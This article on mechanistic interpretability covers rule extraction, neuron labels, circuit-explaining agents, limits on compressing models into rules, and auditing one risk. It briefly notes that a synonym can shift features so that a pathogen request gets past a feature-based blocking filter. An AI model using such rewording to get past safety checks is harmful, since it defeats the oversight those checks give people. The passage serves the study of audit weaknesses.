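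Shorter rules aren't always more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people on the plausibility of rules from four domains. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two domains people preferred longer ones. The researchers relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a part of it. An extra condition can make a rule sound better informed, even though it can never increase the number of cases the rule covers.

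This result doesn't contradict the surveys in which larger classifiers caused trouble, because the study measured which rules people found plausible, not whether they could apply them. The preference for longer rules is a hazard in an audit because a long rule may persuade the auditor without being more faithful to the network.

In a doctoral thesis on such biases, Kliegr also found evidence that people pay too little attention to how many examples support a rule. A rule that is right on 5 of 5 examples has a better percentage than one that is right on 95 of 100, but a rule that is right only 80% of the time has a 33% chance of a perfect score on five examples. Kliegr found limited evidence that people misunderstand "and". For example, someone might read a rule for "applicants with low incomes and applicants without guarantors" as requiring both conditions, or as covering either group. Kliegr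 argues that more concise models would reduce many of these biases, which is a reason to use short rules even when readers prefer longer ones.

### When the condition is a label

The loan rule in a small network uses conditions such as income, which have names before anyone trains the network. In a transformer, someone has to name the neuron or feature first. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) lists clarity and parsimony as separate properties of an explanation, and a feature's label can easily be short without being clear.

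In 2023, Bills and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity from it and comparing the predictions with the real activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. (They are not the group that translated transformers into D-RASP programs.)

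One test of each explanation checked whether the neuron fired on sentences containing words and phrases that another language model had listed as fitting the explanation. A second test searched a large collection of texts for passages on which the neuron fired, and checked whether those fitted the explanation. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the examples that its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the examples on which the neuron fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentions no day.

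Errors like these compound when a rule has several conditions. If two features each fire on 64% of the cases their labels describe, and do so independently, both fire on only 41% of the cases that meet both labels. An auditor who relied on the labels would expect the rule to apply more than twice as often as it does.

Within this group, labels with higher GPT-4 scores didn't do better in the new test (the correlation was −0.1). The score used only ten passages per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can affect the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

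Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their explanations suggest. If a set of neurons represents years, copying their activity from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran these tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. On most tasks, though not on numbers, neurons they chose by explanation had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons they chose by measuring activity on the relevant words had much larger effects on every task, so the model did contain neurons that mattered, but the explanations mostly failed to identify them. No single neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour on any task.

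These results concern a 2023 labelling method applied to single neurons, which often have several meanings. But in the later Gemma-2-2B test, labels for autoencoder features did only slightly better than labels for neurons, even neurons with random weights.

Even a roughly correct explanation can be too vague to apply. One explanation was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their tests, so their figures don't include the effect of this vagueness. An auditor applying a rule to real messages can't remove the ambiguous ones. The researchers suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English.

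### Agents that explain circuits

Labelling components by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language-model agents, which can run experiments as well as read examples. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) tested this approach on 84 small transformers with 163 components whose functions were already known. The transformers perform tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. They were compiled from RASP programs, then trained further to make their weights more like those of ordinary models.

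The agent, HyVE, received the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component it observed the activations, proposed a role and wrote code for an ablation or patching test. If the test refuted the proposal, it could try again, up to three proposals in all. At the end, it gave each component one of five tags:

- **Indicator**: detects whether a token has some property (a detector).
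- **Aggregator**: summarizes many positions, for example by counting.
- **Router**: copies content from one position to another.
- **Mapper**: transforms the value at each position separately.
- **Combiner**: merges two or more signals.

It also described each component's role in words and stated what task the whole circuit performs. Two language models graded these descriptions, and the lower grade counted. A partly correct description of a component earned half a point.

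| Model behind the agent | Correct tags | Score for role descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 46% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 58% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 59% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores look better than they are because a component's type narrows down its tag. In the benchmark, every mapper, indicator and combiner is an MLP, and every aggregator and router is an attention head. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are mappers, and of the 43 heads, 32 are aggregators. Tagging every MLP "mapper" and every head "aggregator" without running anything would be right for 104 of 163 components, or 64%. The role descriptions are a harder test, and the best agent scored only 59% on them.

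Correct task descriptions are also weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit, because it could often infer the task from the examples. The agent was instructed to trust the examples if they conflicted with the mechanism. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure, it described the task correctly as often as HyVE did. But it intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in four others it never loaded the model.

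The agents were better at proposing roles than at testing them. In a sample of 17 components, the three commercial models nearly always proposed roles that followed from what they had observed. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but about half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were often incomplete.

One of the transformers calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". The agent correctly identified an MLP that detects "x", and confirmed this by swapping the MLP's output between "x" and other tokens. It then described a later head as attending mainly to the "x" tokens, but the head attends equally to all the tokens so far and averages the detector's signal. The agent planned to test its description by replacing the head's output with its average and checking whether the answer got worse. The answer would get worse under either description, so the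 test couldn't reveal the mistake. Inspecting the attention weights would have revealed it, because on "c x a" the head gives each token about a third of its attention.

Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. People judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the benchmark, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause. One circuit is too little evidence to compare these models in general, but the result suggests that a good score on small artificial circuits doesn't reliably predict performance on real ones.

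Claude's work on one head shows what the procedure can add. Claude first proposed that the head was the main route for the third number. Removing the head didn't lower accuracy, so Claude rejected this and proposed that the head was a backup. It then removed the head together with two others that carry the same number, and accuracy fell further than when it removed only those two. An auditor who relied on the first ablation would have concluded that the head did nothing.

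Running the benchmark cost between $34 and $148 with the commercial models, or at most $1.76 per circuit on average, so money is not the main obstacle. Khan and colleagues recommend using such agents as assistants and leaving failed and incomplete experiments visible so people can review them.

### An audit record for one rule

An auditor could keep these kinds of evidence apart by writing a record for each rule. The record below is for an imaginary language model that reads messages sent to a bank and answers "escalate" or "standard". The numbers in the record are invented.

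| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Condition | Feature 411 is active. Label: "the customer reports a stolen card" |
| Reliability of the label | The feature fires on 88 of 100 new messages that report a stolen card. Of 100 new messages on which it fires, 80 report one |
| Action | Raises the logit of "escalate", usually by 2 to 4. Predicted answer: "escalate" |
| Exception | Feature 87 is active. Label: "the customer has cancelled the card" |
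| Inputs covered | 10,000 English messages from January, in their natural proportions. The condition holds in 330, and the exception applies to 30 of these |
| Fidelity on positives | The model escalates 500 messages, and the rule predicts 270 of them (54%) |
| Fidelity on negatives | The model doesn't escalate 9,500 messages, and the rule agrees on 9,470 (99.7%) |
| Precision | The rule predicts 300 escalations, and 270 are right (90%) |
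| Intervention | Setting feature 411 to zero in those 270 messages changes 189 answers to "standard". Doing the same with a random active feature changes 8 |
| Left unexplained | 311 of 500 escalations (62%) |
| Unfinished tests | Messages in other languages: the code failed, so there is no result |

The extracted rule agrees with the model on 97.4% of messages, but a rule that never predicted "escalate" would agree on 95%. The extracted rule seldom raises a false alarm, but it misses nearly half of the model's escalations.

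The unexplained share combines two groups of escalations. The rule doesn't predict 230 of them. It correctly predicts another 81, but the model still escalates those messages without feature 411, so something else must be enough to produce the answer. That could be a different rule or a backup like the head in Llama-3-8B. Treating every correct prediction as explained would have given an unexplained share of 46%, which is too low if the aim is to explain why the model escalated each message.

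The exception is a good place to look for a counterexample because it rests on only 30 messages. It also works like an absence rule, so texts that strongly activate feature 411 may not reveal it. The auditor reads the 30 messages and finds that all of them are about a cancelled card. They fit the label, but they also fit a broader one, "the customer has cancelled something". The two labels differ only for customers who report a theft and have cancelled something other than a card, and January's messages include no such case.

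The auditor therefore writes 50 messages such as "My card was stolen this morning." The model escalates 47 of them. The auditor then extends each of the 47 with a remark about another cancellation, such as "so I cancelled my dinner booking", and the model escalates only 14. The extra length alone might have caused the drop, so the auditor also tries "so I postponed my dinner booking", and the model escalates 45. Finally, the auditor sets feature 87 to zero in the 33 messages that the model stopped escalating, and the model escalates 30 of them again.

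For the message "My card was stolen this morning, so I cancelled my dinner booking", the rule in words predicts "escalate" because the customer hasn't cancelled the card, but the model doesn't escalate. The rule in terms of features predicts this correctly, because feature 87 is active and the exception applies. The auditor should correct the feature's label to "the customer has cancelled something" and tell the bank that its model can fail to escalate a theft when a customer mentions an unrelated cancellation.

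## Do modern circuits resist compression into rules?

The bank's auditor had no explanation for 62% of the model's escalations. Better tools might find rules for them, or there might be no short rules to find. The claim that modern networks resist compression into rules can mean four different things:

- No short description reproduces a whole model exactly.
- No short description reproduces a whole model approximately.
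- A given behaviour, such as refusing to write malware, has no short description.
- Short descriptions exist, but finding them costs too much.

Mathematical limits on description length apply mainly to whole models. Researchers can study single behaviours through experiments on circuits, but a failure to find a short rule is hard to interpret because they may just have used the wrong tools.

### The case for resistance

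Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to avoid losing. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, contrast this with Go, for which nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. They describe the rules of good Go play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

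Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be more like Go. Much of what such a network stores is arbitrary information about the world, for example that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. In complex domains, shorter approximations also tend to perform badly. They add that people have so far needed a compact description to understand something meaningfully. They conclude that researchers understand the few pages of code that train a network far better than they understand the trained network.

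The point about arbitrary information is strong and leads to the counting argument below, but the evidence about approximations is weaker. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress photo-classifying networks below about 100,000 parameters. That was a limit of the available methods, so short descriptions might have existed undiscovered. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may eventually understand such networks.

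In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that if a paragraph could capture an advanced model's behaviour, the model itself could probably be much smaller. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or one paragraph.

This inference is sound for a whole model, since a description that reproduces all of the model's behaviour would itself be a small model, though perhaps a slow one. It doesn't apply to a single behaviour, because a paragraph on how a model closes quotation marks can't replace the model. The weights may also contain a lot of repetition, so their size is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

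Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who argued in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. But simple rules may exist that nobody can apply without a network to compute their conditions. One of J-Miner's formulas used at most five conditions and matched a spam classifier on 98% of messages, but all of its conditions were internal states that the classifier had to compute first.

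### A million unrelated facts

Suppose a model answers a million questions correctly. Each question has 1,024 equally likely answers, and the answers are independent. Specifying one answer takes 10 bits, so the whole set takes 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

Changing the form of the rules can't avoid this. There are 2^10,000,000 possible sets of answers but fewer than 2^9,900,001 descriptions of at most 9.9 million bits, so fewer than one set in 2^99,999 can be shortened by even 1%. If each rule has the form "if the question is about x, answer y", the description needs about a million rules. A programmer could replace them with one rule, "find x in the table and give the answer beside it", but the table would still have a million entries.

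The argument depends on the facts being unrelated, but many facts are related. A list of the country, currency, main language and continent of 1,000 cities has 4,000 entries. If the cities lie in 50 countries, and the other three facts depend only on the country, then the list can be replaced by 1,000 entries that give each city's country and 150 that give the other three facts for each country. The more a model's knowledge has this kind of structure, the shorter its description can be.

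A long description may still be easy to audit. An auditor can check a table with a million entries one entry at a time, and can find the relevant entry immediately by searching. The counting argument limits how short a complete set of rules can be, but an auditor may not need to read every rule.

### Exact and approximate descriptions

An explanation that is significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something. If the explanation always agreed with the model, it would be a program for the model that is shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. The result follows almost directly from the definition, and it matters little in practice because the only input where the two differ could be a text that nobody will ever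 write.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the model's performance. In simplified notation, they prove that

−log Q(y|x) + L + 2 log(L + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives output y on input x, and L is the length of a completely faithful explanation of what the model does on that input. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y, and c is a constant. Someone with the explanation could reconstruct the model's probabilities and use them to write y in a short code. The explanation and the code together make a program for y, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest one. Suzuki and Wang conclude that in a complex environment, a model that performs well can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful.

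This limit is weak for a single output, because a program can contain a copy of y, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of y. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the model's answer, and it requires almost nothing for a spam classifier that outputs one word. The limit becomes much stricter if we treat a million questions as a single input. Then y is a list of a million answers, and if the facts are unrelated and the model gives each answer a probability near 1, an explanation of the whole model needs about 10 million bits, as in the counting argument.

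Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work, but Rao claims to prove that, for a random table of yes/no answers, any explanation even slightly shorter than the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false as stated. An explanation that lists three-quarters of the table and answers "yes" to everything else would be wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. Rao's proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

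The value of an approximation to a language model depends on which inputs people give it. Suppose users ask about a million unrelated facts, and ask about the second most popular fact half as often as the first, the third one-third as often, and so on. A list of the 1,000 most popular facts then covers 52% of their questions, and a list of 10,000 covers 68%. Covering 90% takes about 237,000 entries. Whether a short approximate description exists therefore depends on how much error the auditor will accept. A short, highly faithful description of a whole language model is unlikely, but none of these proofs rules one out for a real model.

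### Superposition and compensation

A model can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose a stream with two dimensions represents three features. Their directions can be 120° apart, which gives each pair a dot product of −0.5. A detector that reads along the first direction gets 1 when only the first feature is present, but 0.5 when the second is present too. If the detector's threshold is 0.6, the rule "if feature 1, fire" needs the exception "unless feature 2 or 3 is also present".

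Adding dimensions reduces interference between features but doesn't eliminate it. In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, but if 100 other features are active at the same strength, their combined interference is typically about 0.3. In preliminary work, Anthropic also found significant evidence of superposition in attention and of attention representations that span several layers.

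Superposition makes rules about individual neurons long and full of exceptions. Rules about features could still be short if researchers knew which directions in activation space represent those features, so superposition is mainly evidence that short rules are hard to find.

Ablation can also hide a rule. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of the right answer, and the nearest rival has a logit of 2. Removing either head leaves the answer unchanged, so each seems unnecessary, but removing both changes it. Compensation is harder to detect because the second head normally adds nothing and becomes active only when the first is missing. The backup head that Claude found in Llama-3-8B may be an example. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a model's overall behaviour often changes little after researchers remove entire layers, and they infer that individual components offer little insight.

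A backup component may add only one condition to an extracted rule, such as "if head A or head B carries the number". Finding the backup is harder, because a researcher could remove ten suspected components in 1,023 different combinations.

### Anthropic's replacement models

To get around superposition, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, which are easier to interpret. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In a small 18-layer model, they used 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active at each token.

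This replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The figure therefore doesn't measure whether the replacement reproduces the original's errors.

The transcoders do not fully reproduce the MLPs' outputs. The normalized error was 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had 30 million features. An error in one layer also changes the inputs to later layers, so errors can build up.

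When they study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing amounts back as "error nodes" and keep the attention patterns fixed. The corrected model matches the original's output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work alike. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are tokens, active features, error nodes and possible outputs. As in the transcoder method of Dunefsky and colleagues, a link between two features measures how much the first contributes directly to the second's reading.

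Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the method prunes the graph. For one prompt that ends in an acronym, four levels of pruning gave these results:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by importance, that comes from the remaining features and tokens rather than from error nodes or pruned parts. Increasing the number of nodes from 27 to 55 raises completeness by 12 points, but increasing it from 137 to 236 adds only 4. This resembles the heavy tail that Lillicrap and Kording describe for Go, though these figures come from only one prompt.

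Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In one successful case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests the short rule "if the question asks for the capital of state S, answer with the capital of S". But the rule depends on a table of capitals, and the model also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

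Several things could explain why some prompts gave no insight. The original graphs did not explain why an attention head attends where it does, a gap that Kamath and colleagues later addressed. In other cases, error nodes hid the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't be used to trace the refusal back to the request. The refusal could still follow a short rule.

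The features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders had even narrower features. The number of rules such a method produces therefore depends on the size of the transcoder as well as on the model.

### Weights that apply to every prompt

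An attribution graph explains one prompt, whereas a rule should cover many. The transcoder also has global weights between features, which are the same for every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found these harder to read than the graphs. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them. Two features that are never active together can have a large weight that never affects the model's behaviour, which the researchers call interference.

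As a remedy, they multiply each weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × (average of s × t) / (average of t)

where s is the activation of the feature that sends the signal and t is that of the feature that receives it. The fraction is the average strength of the sender when the receiver is active, with more importance given to strong activations of the receiver. Three invented pairs illustrate the effect:

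| Relation between the features | V | Average sender strength when the receiver is active | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender helps activate receiver | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Never active on the same texts | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender always silences receiver | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The adjustment correctly removes the interference in the second row, but it also removes the real suppression in the third. An auditor who relied on the adjusted weights could miss exceptions such as "twitter", which kept the web address feature inactive. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment handles inhibition poorly.

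Restricting the analysis to features active on two-digit addition made the global weights much easier to read. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, most of the remaining links made sense, such as one from a feature for "6 + 9" to features for sums ending in 5. But the resulting description was still long. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on these problems, while the complete table of sums has only 10,000 entries. The rule "add the two numbers" is short, but it describes the task rather than how the model does it or when it will go wrong.

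### Replications and newer tools

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found MLP neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The transcoder had 589,824 features, 16 times the number of neurons in the model's MLPs, but an average of 79 were active at a time. Its token accuracy was 59%. A transcoder can thus shorten the description of the model's computation on each prompt, even though its full list of features is longer than the list of neurons.

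Goodfire found features that promote later years, but they were messier than the known neurons. One was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and mainly promoted numbers from about 10 to 30. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11. One influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. If a general mechanism is split into many narrow features, extraction will produce more rules than the mechanism needs. But Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, and suggests that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

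Training the transcoders has become easier. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library that trained a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. The transcoder's replacement score was about 0.8, which means its features linked about 80% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens. By comparison, Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a 2023 study in which researchers needed months to analyse one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The two tasks are very different, because someone still has to interpret a trained transcoder.

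Easier tools may not produce the same findings. Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", at the line break before it writes a line of poetry. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reproduced the effect of their interventions in smaller open models but could not find features for planned words at the line break. Two methods of choosing features also led to different conclusions. The smaller models may work differently, or the tools may have missed the mechanism.

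### Behaviours that compress

Some behaviours have short descriptions. The copying program has seven lines and the circuit for quotation marks needs only four rules, although the first came from a small model with a single task and the second from a model trained to be sparse. A replacement can also be much more faithful on a narrow task. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), transcoders for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched its next token 98.7% of the time on prompts for a few memory tasks. The prompts were too different for a fair comparison with Anthropic's 50%.

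Whether a behaviour can be compressed into rules also depends on how broadly one defines it. Any answer to a single prompt has the trivial rule "if the input is this prompt, give this answer". A useful rule has to cover many inputs and be much shorter than a list of them. Most current methods explain why a model produces a single token, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that behaviours that unfold over many tokens are still hard to summarize. For example, if a model gradually led a customer toward a bad loan, a small circuit explaining one word of its advice would not describe the strategy.

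Training sometimes favours compact mechanisms. In grokking, a network first seems only to memorize its training data, then suddenly begins to succeed on new examples. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), this change typically comes with a fall in measures of the network's internal complexity. One general method can replace a long list of memorized examples only when the examples follow a pattern, so training cannot find a general rule for a million unrelated facts.

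Further training can also concentrate a behaviour into a smaller circuit, as *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes. Over 96 runs, the resulting circuit chose the same answer as the unmodified model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. The paper warns, however, that a circuit can fit the retrained model without reproducing the original. A company could avoid this problem by deploying the retrained model, so that the auditor examines the model that customers use.

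### Rules for a single risk

An auditor rarely needs to understand a whole model. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. If the concern is that a bank's model ignores reports of stolen cards, its knowledge of unrelated subjects such as poetry is mostly irrelevant, and the counting argument no longer applies to most of what the model stores.

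This works well for finding faults. The rule for the imaginary bank explained only 38% of the model's escalations, but it led the auditor to the failure involving a cancelled dinner booking. Ruling out a fault is much harder. Suppose a model should reveal an account balance only after an identity check. An auditor might find a short, faithful rule, "if the customer has passed the check, reveal the balance". The bank also needs to know that nothing else, such as a request to summarize the conversation, makes the model reveal it. Showing this requires accounting for every other mechanism in the model, including those nobody has explained. Compact proofs cover the unexplained parts by assuming worst-case behavior, but their guarantees were weak even for a single attention head.

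Hendrycks and Hiscott's best argument is that compression loses edge cases, which are often where the risks are. If an exception occurs in one message in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An attacker who looks for the exception may find it much sooner.

Circuits also tend to reproduce a model's correct answers better than its errors. For the task with two names, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that one circuit found automatically reproduced only 9.3% of the model's errors. When the researchers repeated the search with 500 errors and 500 correct answers, the figure rose to 44.2%. On a set of science questions, circuits still reproduced errors less well than correct answers, even though errors made up 38.4% of the examples used in the search. Giving a method more examples of the risk therefore helps but may not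 be enough.

Rewording a message can also make a rule's conditions fail. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 most active features in five models before and after rewording. Replacing one word with a synonym left an average of roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 in place, depending on the model and the type of feature, while rephrasing the whole sentence left roughly 5 to 14. In the paper's illustration, an auditor's system blocks a request about cultivating a pathogen, but a synonym shifts the main features to "workplace culture" and the request gets through.

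Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements, and a faithful description should change when the model's computation does. Ladner and Althoff also retrained a sparse autoencoder to stay close to GPT-2 under such changes. This lowered the upper bound they could prove on the error by about 90%, but they could still prove for only two or three of the 20 features that the feature would remain among the most active.

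An auditor can use some of the unexplained part. Error nodes dominated the graph for the scrambled malware request, so a system could send any message with that much unexplained activity to a human reviewer, whatever the rules predict. How practical this is would depend on how many harmless messages, such as those with spelling mistakes or unusual names, also produce large errors.
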